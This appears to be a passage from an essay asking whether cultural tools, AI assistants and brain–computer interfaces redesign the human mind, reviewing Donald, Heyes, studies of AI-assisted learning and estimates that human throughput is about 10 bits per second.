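### Donald's external symbolic storage

In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), the psychologist Merlin Donald described three major transitions between the minds of apes and those of modern humans. In the first, early humans became able to represent events through deliberate movement and gesture. In the second, they acquired spoken language, which let them create shared stories about their world. In the third, people invented what Donald called external symbolic storage, which includes pictures, written records and mathematical notation.

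The first two transitions involved changes to human biology, but the third did not have to. Donald contrasted engrams, the memory traces in a brain, with "exograms", memory records outside it. An exogram can last for centuries and hold far more than anyone could memorize, and several people can examine and revise it together. Someone working on a long proof writes down a step, notices a mistake and corrects it, so the page is part of a cycle that memory alone could not sustain for long. Donald therefore treated external storage as a stage in the evolution of the mind, comparable to the earlier two.

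A defender of the scaffold view can accept nearly all of this history and still say that only the equipment changed. Donald's case is more convincing as a claim about what people and their records can do together than as a claim about the person alone. But people need years of training to use the records. If that training gives them new mental processes, external storage has changed their minds as well as their surroundings.

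### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that culture produces new mental processes. Her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) describes certain mechanisms of thought as mental machines that humans have created, "embodied in our nervous systems". In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) compared these mechanisms to mills, and the beliefs and techniques that people pass on to grist. Most theories of cultural evolution concern the grist, but she argued that people also inherit the mills from their culture, and that these include imitation, language and "mindreading", the ability to work out what others think and feel.

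Literacy is her clearest case. Brain-imaging studies confirm that reading depends on specialized mechanisms in the brain, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for it. If those mechanisms work well, culture must have shaped them. Children acquire them gradually as parents and teachers demonstrate, correct and encourage, and over some years the children's way of processing print comes to resemble the adults'.

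On this theory, the "starter kit" that a child inherits genetically is extensive but differs only slightly from a chimpanzee's. Compared with other apes, humans are more tolerant of one another, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful general abilities for learning and self-control. Building on these traits, children develop the specialized mechanisms by interacting with people who already have them.

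Imitation shows how that might work. A boy who sees a man clasp his hands behind his back can do the same without seeing his own hands. Heyes proposes that children learn to link the sight of an action with the feeling of performing it by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors and having adults imitate them. Many psychologists have thought that humans are born with a mechanism for making this link, but Heyes cites a large study of newborns that found no imitation of any of the 11 gestures it tested. In another experiment, after briefly moving in step with a robot, adults who at first did not tend to imitate it did so as readily as they imitated people.

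Her evidence on mindreading includes a natural experiment among deaf people in Nicaragua. The first group learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it had very few words for mental states, and the second group learned it later, when it had more. The first group was ten years older, but its members were less likely to pass a test of understanding that another person can hold a false belief. If people learned about minds mainly by introspection or by working out theories for themselves, the extra ten years should have helped.

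This only partly refutes Yudkowsky. Gadgets such as imitation are algorithms that people use without knowing how they work, so they seem to belong on his cognitive level, and people do pass them on. But Heyes agrees that the machinery for learning has stayed much the same. She reports no evidence of major qualitative changes to associative learning in the human line, though humans probably form associations faster than other apes and form more of them at once. People have used that machinery to build new mechanisms. Yudkowsky is right about the learning algorithms, but "the brain's algorithms" on his cognitive level also include the ones that people learn, which culture can change.

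If Heyes is right that much of the difference between human and chimpanzee thinking comes from gadgets, that difference does not directly measure what better neural circuitry can do. It may still support Yudkowsky indirectly, since on Heyes's account a few small genetic changes let humans acquire everything else.

### Objections to Heyes

A commentary published with the *Précis* called the book provocative but premature, and accused Heyes of using evidence selectively and interpreting it by double standards. The dispute covers how heritable imitation and mindreading are, and what twin studies can show. Heyes had cited a finding that five-year-old identical twins are no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins, which she took to suggest that genes have little influence on individual differences in that ability.

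Another difficulty is that, in experiments that track eye movements, apes and infants too young to talk seem to anticipate what somebody with a false belief will do. If they use the same mechanism as adults, people cannot have acquired it from conversation. Heyes thinks the mechanisms are different. A second demanding task interferes with adults' explicit reasoning about beliefs, but not with their quick, implicit anticipation. Some people with autism can also reason explicitly about beliefs, although they have trouble with implicit anticipation.

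Language is even more contested. Heyes describes herself as an outsider on the subject, and she doubts that experiments can currently settle the disagreement between genetic and cultural theories.

An argument about tools needs only cases like literacy, where both sides agree that training produces new mechanisms and that no one inherits genes specifically for reading, so it doesn't depend on her being right in any of these disputes. Even if her account of language is wrong, people could still change how they think by learning a notation.

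Two further difficulties matter more for a singularity, and the first is speed. Heyes suggests that gadgets can change fast enough to keep up with conditions that genetic evolution is too slow to follow, and that human nature can change over historical rather than geological time. Brown's *Is cultural evolution always fast* challenges the idea that cognitive gadgets could evolve rapidly and adaptively. One reason for doubt is that children build these mechanisms over years of interaction with adults, so a new one can spread only as fast as children develop it, whereas a person can adopt a new app in an afternoon.

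The other difficulty is that nobody seems to have designed most of the gadgets. Heyes imagines two groups whose members differ in how accurately they can imitate whole-body movements. The better imitators cooperate and hunt more successfully, so their group attracts more members or gives rise to more new groups, and the better mechanism spreads without anyone needing to know that it exists. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, a reply to her commentators, Heyes (2019) argued that intelligent design has been more important in forming the grist, meaning technologies, practices and ideas, than in forming the mills. So even if culture has redesigned the human mind, people have mostly not done it on purpose, whereas Good's machine was supposed to improve its successors because it understood how to design them.

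### Three senses of "redesign"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three kinds of change:

- **New resources.** A person has more information or computing power available but uses it by the same mental processes as before.
- **New learned procedures.** A person acquires a way of thinking that they did not have, while the brain machinery that learned it stays the same.
- **Altered neural machinery.** Something changes the biological system that does the learning, such as the brain's size, its speed or the rules by which it adapts. The ordinary effects of learning on connections do not count.

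New resources alone are not a redesign, though people often call them one. Many inventions bring more than one kind of change.

| Change | New resources? | New learned procedures? | Altered neural machinery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Yes, lasting records | Yes, reading and composing on the page | No |
| Positional numerals | Yes, a compact notation | Yes, written arithmetic | No |
| Scientific method | Only through what it discovers | Yes, ways of testing ideas | No |
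| Web search | Yes, on a very large scale | A few, such as choosing search terms | No |
| Edited genome | No | Not directly | Yes, if the edit affects how the brain develops or works |

Positional numerals show how a notation can bring a procedure with it. A digit's value depends on its place, so the 4 in 47 means forty. To multiply 47 by 36, a child works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. The child needs only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying. Roman numerals record the same quantities, but XLVII and XXXVI have no place-value columns for the child to work in. A book of multiplication tables is a new resource for its owner, but a person who has learned the method can multiply numbers that no table contains.

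The scientific method is more general, because people can apply it to almost any subject, including the methods of science. Researchers can test whether one way of running experiments gives more reliable results than another, then use the better way to run the next test. Web search is mostly a resource. It changes the searcher's procedures somewhat, but it mainly gives them access to answers, which doesn't change how they reason about those answers.

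Editing a genome could reach the metacognitive level, since genes help determine how a brain develops. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether a human modifying those genes would be the same kind of recursion as an AI rewriting its code. He expected relatively slow returns, because people understand very little about how genes affect brains and each round would take about 18 years while the children grew up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 on today's scale would have an enormous effect on society but would not be an intelligence explosion.

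Culture may already have changed the brain through genetic evolution. According to a *Book Review* of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, learning from others became so valuable to early humans that natural selection favored larger brains, which could hold more culture, creating a positive feedback loop. Heyes has looked for evidence that particular gadgets later became genetic instincts and has found none. The two views are compatible, since selection could enlarge a general ability to learn without fixing what people learn. Genetic change takes many generations, so this loop is far too slow to turn present-day tools into a singularity.

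### Which sense Premise 3 needs

Premise 3 is that a mind which redesigns itself can use each gain to make further gains. New resources can also feed a loop of improvement, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. But this loop can improve the tools even if the engineers think exactly as they did before. An argument that relies on it does not need Premise 2, and the idea of a mind redesigning itself does not support it.

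The premise needs at least new learned procedures that help people find better ones. Column multiplication meets this condition only weakly, but the scientific method meets it well, so the premise is true if it means only that such a loop exists. Yudkowsky accepts this much. He wrote that knowledge has built on knowledge with k above 1 while human brains stayed roughly constant, and that discoveries such as science and professional specialization changed the exponents of progress.

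He denies that this loop resembles the one he expects in an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. The human equivalent would be to change the brain's neural machinery, which notebooks, networks and search engines do not do. Someone who expects a singularity from these tools has to argue instead that learned procedures could start to improve much faster than they have since the invention of science, even though people must still teach each new procedure to brains that learn much as they did before.

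## Lasting change: what tools do to the unaided mind

A child who has learned column multiplication can still do it after losing the textbook. So one way to find out whether a tool has given someone a new procedure, and not just a new resource, is to take the tool away and see what they can still do.

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts cognitive artifacts by whether practice with them leaves a skill behind. *Cognitive Artifacts* (Giardino, 2025) defines these as artificial devices designed to aid some mental process. Krakauer calls the artifacts that leave a skill behind "complementary". Expert abacus users can calculate without the abacus by using a mental model of it, and cartographers memorize their maps. He calls calculators and GPS devices "competitive". They also increase what people can do, but without them, he writes, "we are no better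 than when we started".

The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explained why the two kinds of tool have different effects. A calculator gives the answer to 1,237 × 456 almost at once, but the user can't see its algorithm and so has nothing to imitate, whereas the beads of an abacus show every step. Danaher also said that Krakauer had not defined his terms very precisely.

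Krakauer's definitions don't cover people who end up worse than they started. They also treat the effect as a property of the tool, when it may depend on how a person uses it. A driver who studies the route on a GPS screen and then switches the GPS off is using it much as a cartographer uses a map.

"Worse" can also mean either that people lose a skill they had or that they fail to gain one they would have acquired without the tool. Most studies of students measure the second by comparing students who had the tool with students who did not.

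### Reading and schooling

Reading leaves clear traces in the brain. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* summarizes a 2010 study in which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues used functional MRI to compare brain activity in literate and illiterate people. In people who could read, writing activated a patch of the left visual cortex called the visual word form area, and written sentences could activate the whole language network of the left hemisphere. Readers also had stronger responses to the sounds of speech in one of the brain's main speech areas. This last result matters most here because it means that learning to read had changed how people processed speech, which they can hear without any text in front of them.

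People who never learned to read may differ from readers in other ways, such as how poor they were as children. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) avoided this problem in *The emergence of the visual word form* by following the same children over time. They scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school, while the children looked at pictures of words, faces, tools and houses. Ten children is a small sample, but the repeated scans let the researchers compare each child's results with that child's own results from a few months earlier.

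Dehaene's team found that the word area responded less to faces in people who could read, and speculated that literacy might impair their perception of faces. But a weaker response in one area does not show that readers are worse at recognizing people.

Schools teach children to use writing, numerals and much else, and intelligence tests measure what they can do without books or notes. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob examined how schooling affects scores on these tests. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that the meta-analysis covered 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 participants, and found that an additional year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points.

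The estimate depends on the type of study. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists three results from the meta-analysis:

| Comparison | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| An extra year of basic education | 2.06 |
| An extra year of higher education | 1.20 |

The first comparison uses the cut-off date for starting school. Children born just before and just after it are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of lessons. Researchers have also used changes in the law, such as Norway's increase in compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, which took effect at different times in different areas between 1955 and 1972. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men that compared areas before and after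 the change, using the tests the men took at 19 when they entered military service. Each extra year of school added an average of 3.7 points to their scores, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

The figure for higher education is less certain. Nobody assigns people to university at random, so researchers compare students with non-students who had similar earlier test scores. But a single test measures ability imperfectly. If the future students were already somewhat abler than those scores showed, the difference will show up in their later scores and look like a benefit of university. *A formal model* found that the estimated effect shrinks when researchers allow for this measurement error.

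There is strong evidence that basic schooling raises unaided test scores. The evidence that it raises general intelligence is weaker, because school may teach particular skills that the tests use. The gains also seem to shrink at later stages of education, so the early gains probably can't be extrapolated to decades of schooling.

### Search engines and memory

The best-known evidence that search engines weaken memory is *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save the statements remembered fewer of them. In another, people remembered which folder contained a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

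For a large replication project in 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the paper's experiment on whether hard questions make people think of computers, and did not get the original result. This is a reason to be more cautious about the paper, but they did not test its memory findings.

Even if those findings are right, they show only that people put less effort into remembering a fact when they expect to be able to look it up, not that anyone's memory got worse. Someone who had stopped memorizing phone numbers could presumably still memorize one if the phone broke. Psychologists call relying on a tool in this way cognitive offloading, which means using a physical action, such as writing a note or typing a query, to reduce the mental work in a task.

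As mentioned earlier, people who search online can mistake access to information for their own knowledge. This may be the more serious effect, since they would then be slow to notice what they had not learned.

### What students learn with an AI assistant

A search engine mostly replaces remembering, but an AI assistant can also do the reasoning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of how this affects students, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give teacher-designed hints without giving away the answers. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

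During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the group without AI. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than that group. The researchers concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its advantage in practice disappeared in the exam. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, converted the exam results into standard deviations and got −0.19 for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. So GPT Tutor, the better of the two tools, was competitive in Krakauer's sense, since its users ended up about where they would have been without it.

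The students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar drop after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. Across three experiments, 1,222 adults in the United States worked on fractions or reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

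| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu's team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with AI could stay in by copying answers. In the second version, the team screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the difference fell from 17 points to 6.

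These people had missed some practice, and some of them may have stopped trying. They can hardly have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the control group, and nobody lost money by skipping. In the second fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. They tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts until the next day.

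The way people used the AI seems to matter, but they chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the second fractions experiment, those who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The few who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group. The AI can't explain that score if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Participants also chose whether to ask for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Those who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

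### When AI helps

Contractor and Reyes got a more favorable result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half the students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it. About a week later, they returned for a surprise test and essay, also without AI.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. After a week the advantage was 0.21 on the test and 0.24 on the essay, but these estimates are imprecise enough that chance could plausibly explain either. Some students with AI broke the rules on the first test, but nobody did on the second.

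The essays show that assisted work can be a poor guide to what students can do alone. The researchers read the chat logs and found that 61% of AI users had worked with the AI, mainly to get explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. This second group's first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI were slightly worse. The group was only a handful of students, who had chosen how to use the AI, but other experiments have assigned the type of use at random. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered learners toward working with the AI rather than having it do the work, and four of these raised later test scores.

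They also pooled 14 other randomized trials, including Bastani's, and found that AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. So trials don't generally show AI making students learn less. But many of them used a tool or lesson that researchers had designed for learning, while students at home can use whatever they like.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied how students use AI when left to themselves. Using 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county, they compared changes in scores after students started using AI with changes among students who never did. Homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell by 30%. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months, and scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18% over about two years.

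This was not a randomized trial, and its estimates are surprisingly large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg's team point out that averaging several subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure, but even that is several times the loss in Bastani's trial. Students self-reported when they had started using AI. By the end about 80% were using it, so the comparison relies on an unusual minority who never started. Students who were losing interest in school might also have turned to AI for that reason, in which case the estimates would include a decline that would have happened anyway.

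About four-fifths of AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that they were probably having AI do it. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam results.

Differences in how students use the time they save may explain much of the disagreement between the Chinese and Middlebury results. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, with little else to do in the laboratory, so students who saved time on writing spent more of it reading. At home, students can stop when they finish, so an AI assistant that helps them learn more in an hour can still reduce how much they learn over a year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, also found that study time and learning had both fallen since ChatGPT appeared.

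### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, has probably alarmed the public more than any other study. The researchers recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Strömberg and colleagues summarize two of its findings: people who used ChatGPT were less able to recall their own arguments and had less connectivity between brain regions as they wrote.

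Liu and colleagues list the essay-writing study by Kosmyna's team among studies with small samples, which makes its estimates unreliable. The lower brain activity it measured is also what one would expect if ChatGPT was writing much of the essay. The poor recall is easy to explain too, since people had not thought of all the arguments themselves. The paper's subtitle refers to "cognitive debt", but to show a lasting debt, researchers would need to randomly assign many people to months of use or non-use and then test them all without AI.

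The better trials have not shown this either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them, including one by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library understood it less well afterwards than those who worked without AI. It cautions that these results do not establish durable loss of skill. There is no evidence that the programmers became worse at what they already knew.

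### If the tool is always there

Even if AI assistants make people worse at working alone, they could still amplify what people can do. If the tool is reliably present, the person and tool together can become more capable even as the person alone becomes less so. Otto can find the museum only with his notebook, and nobody would assess an astronomer by taking away the telescope. Exams are one of the few situations in which the Chinese students had to manage without AI.

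The person still has to contribute something, and a student who hands in a chatbot's reply unchanged contributes nothing. As people lose unaided skill, more of their work may become like that student's, no matter how reliable the connection is.

They might help check the AI's work, for example. *Generative AI Without Guardrails* argues that students need some mathematics of their own to notice when the AI has made a mistake. There is some evidence of a problem among experienced professionals too. A study of colonoscopies found that doctors detected less on their own after AI had come into use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that such a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or patient mix, or from longer-term trends. It proposes introducing the tool in a random order and testing people at intervals with the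 tool switched off.

Premise 3 requires more than checking, because people can use each gain to make further gains only if some of them understand the tools well enough to improve them. That understanding has prerequisites. Liu and colleagues note that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never grasps fractions will struggle with algebra. A child who has always had the tool may therefore never become an engineer, even though someone who is already an engineer may manage perfectly well while depending on it.

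The damage would take years to appear, because today's experts learned their skills before the tools existed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies and governments now collect on AI make it much easier to see people using existing skills than forming new ones. In one experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, in which AI reduces demand for junior programmers and leaves those who are hired with fewer chances to learn. It reports that employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. AI may not be the only reason.

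Nobody has the numbers needed to say how much this matters. Suppose a new tool doubles what each toolmaker can do. If half as many people in the next generation become toolmakers, total output is no higher than before. If the number falls by a tenth, total output is still 80% higher. A modest loss of skill would therefore slow the loop of improvement without stopping it, as long as the tools kept getting much better.

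AI systems might also take over improving the tools, so that human skill no longer limited progress. But the runaway would then be the one Good described, caused by machines rather than by amplified people.

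## Brain–computer interfaces: whether a closer connection matters

Notebooks, search engines and AI assistants all reach the brain through the eyes and ears, and people operate them with their hands or voices. A brain–computer interface, or BCI, bypasses part of that route. Some BCIs record brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine, while others stimulate the brain to send it signals. Vinge counted intimate interfaces among the possible routes to a singularity. A tool connected directly to neurons might change the mind's design even if ordinary tools do not.

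### The merger claim

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, and Elon Musk have both argued that people with smartphones are already partly merged with machines. Roughly, they argue that the phone does some of its owner's remembering and calculating, and that the slow connection between the two is the main limit on what they can do together. The owner takes in information only as fast as they can read and replies only as fast as they can type with their thumbs, while the phone can exchange data with other machines millions of times faster. On this view, a fast enough connection would make the machine's abilities the owner's own.

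Musk helped found Neuralink in 2016 to build that connection. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his explanation: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He wants people to be able to live in symbiosis with AI. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, Vance reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one.

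The dispute over whether a phone is already part of its owner is the same as the one over Otto's notebook. The claim about slow input and output is new, and researchers can test it.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people carry out tasks at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can pick out one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so a person working at this rate in effect chooses one of about a thousand alternatives every second.

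Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is 2 words per second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The last figure is low because English is very predictable. Anyone who has read "the typist copied the manuscrip" knows what comes next, so the final "t" adds almost no information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit on average. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and the typist would produce 47 bits per second. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down drastically when they have to type random letters. The calculation also leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, since that doesn't change the text.

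People take in information slowly even when they don't have to act on it at the same time, which counts against Musk's suggestion that the typist's fingers are the slow part. Zheng and Meister separated the two steps using competitions to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record-holder studied the scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which would be odd if their hands were the main limit. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

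The figure of 10 is approximate. Rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognizing objects. Estimates also depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses deliver.

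The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that difference in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue against implants for healthy people. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a large visual cortex specialized for interpreting them. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, with much less risk and expense. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists health risks among his reasons for doubting that interfaces will produce superintelligence.

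If the eye already supplies about a million times more information than a person can act on, sending more information straight to the brain will not help much. Someone who can't keep up with the scientific literature needs a better summary or more time to think, rather than a faster way to receive papers.

### What the critics dispute

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thinking but not to the unconscious control of movement. They think movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. This is a serious objection to using 10 bits per second as the figure for a whole person. It gives much less support to the merger claim, which is about getting thoughts out of the head,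 and Xie and Alanwar still use the figure for language, reading and deliberate choice.

In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, the implant maker Paradromics estimates the information rate of human movement. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each of them 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But the calculation treats every posture as equally likely at each sample. A bent knee is probably still bent a tenth of a second later, and a walking person's joints move in a regular pattern. The true rate must therefore be lower, though it could easily be well above 10 bits per second.

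The company's other objection is more persuasive. A computer could describe the Grand Canyon to a blind person in a few words, but hearing the description isn't the same as seeing the canyon. An implant meant to restore an experience may need far more data than one meant to complete a task. Paradromics sells fast connections to the brain, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which it also published, Angle still accepts that perception and behavior seem limited to less than 50 bits per second across many tasks.

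Some people suspect that they absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens adapted to an environment of vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if they learned this perfectly, they acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that the lesson contained little information, but it is weaker evidence about unconscious learning in general.

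Musk cares most about the possibility that people have a fast stream of thought that they never express. Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion. A person could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel able to do them all, though they will do only one. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because all the measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary equipment. The measurements therefore don't rule out a faster inner stream, and only experiments can show how large it is. But Jiang also gives reasons to expect a slow one. A few choices per second are enough to direct very complicated behavior. Someone solving a Rubik's cube, for example, only has to decide which face to turn, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details.

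Bits per second are also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player choosing one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, whether grandmaster or beginner. The grandmaster's choice is better because of the thinking behind it, and a faster way of announcing moves would not improve the beginner's game. The low rate therefore suggests that a faster connection, by itself, is the wrong way to improve human minds, though it doesn't prove that they are near their limit.

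### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that Neuralink had 21 participants by the end of January 2026 and trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The trials enroll people with severe paralysis. Most trials test control of a computer or phone, one tests control of a robotic arm, and a newer one aims to restore speech.

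The company has since said that it has worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that this does not mean the agency has approved the implant, which remains experimental. The company did not give the trial's size or length in its announcement.

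The typing calculation makes it possible to compare the speeds of implants that produce text with ordinary communication:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Neuralink participants, best reported typing | 40 | 3 |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |

The speech and handwriting results come from research papers that Zheng and Meister cite. The Neuralink figure comes from the company itself. Participants reached it by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

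Neuralink's results for moving a cursor are more impressive. It says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, that several participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. But these numbers depend heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 5 or 6 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse, and less than half a bit for the Brainfingers device, which does not require surgery. A cursor score from one study therefore can't be compared with a mouse score from another, and neither can be compared directly with the figures for text.

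An implant that matches a mouse would be a large gain for someone who can't move their hands. Tesla Mag reports that Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed for ten years, has gone back to studying neuroscience, and that another participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Zheng and Meister argue that many paralyzed people could speak to a machine instead, such as by telling a robotic arm to fetch a drink. Paradromics replies that people want to act for themselves, and some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can't speak clearly enough to give commands.

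A healthy person with the same implant would have undergone brain surgery to do what they could already do with a computer mouse. The text implants are still slower than a good typist. One participant scored slightly above the average for mouse users, but that is weak evidence of enhancement because some able-bodied people do too. These trials are designed to restore lost functions, and they provide little evidence of how far an implant could take a healthy person beyond normal ability.

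### A faster channel or more machinery

Jiang distinguishes the number of neural signals a device can record or stimulate, the number of brain states software can tell apart, and the amount of information a person can use or express. Engineers can directly increase the first by adding electrodes. More electrodes also help with the other two, for example by reducing errors, but Jiang expects the returns to diminish.

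A speech implant, for example, has to distinguish the words a user is trying to say from those the user is silently reading, imagining or holding back. More electrodes would detect more of both, but the user would still have to decide which words to say. Predicting words, as autocomplete does, can save some of this effort, but a system that sends a word the user never chose isn't expressing that person's thoughts any faster.

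A faster connection to an unchanged brain gives a person a new resource or quicker access to an old one. Otto's notebook would still be a notebook if he could consult it without opening it. The medical student who uses an implant for 17 hours a day may meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of constancy better than most phone owners do, but he could still be thinking exactly as he did before.

Machinery that takes part in thinking would be different. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) paraphrased the science fiction writer David Brin, who imagined computers forming "a kind of neo-neocortex". The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain and supports reasoning and language. In Brin's picture, the computer would add processing power while the biological brain supplied desires and goals.

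Suppose such a device let a person keep fifty intermediate results in mind at once. They could compare lines of argument that people now have to take one at a time, including in subjects they had never studied. That would change how the person thinks, so it would count as a redesign even though the original neurons stayed the same. By the parity principle, an external device with an equally close connection would count too.

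The figure of 10 bits per second does not rule this out, since it describes the output of a whole person. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about that much, so an artificial piece of cortex might have to exchange far more with the surrounding tissue, and the number of electrodes would then matter.

The difficulty is knowing what to connect them to. Meister told The Transmitter that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in making decisions, needs a billion neurons. No one knows why people can follow only one train of thought at a time, either. Without an explanation, engineers can't tell what they would need to add to remove the limit, and none of the Neuralink trials described above is designed to remove it.

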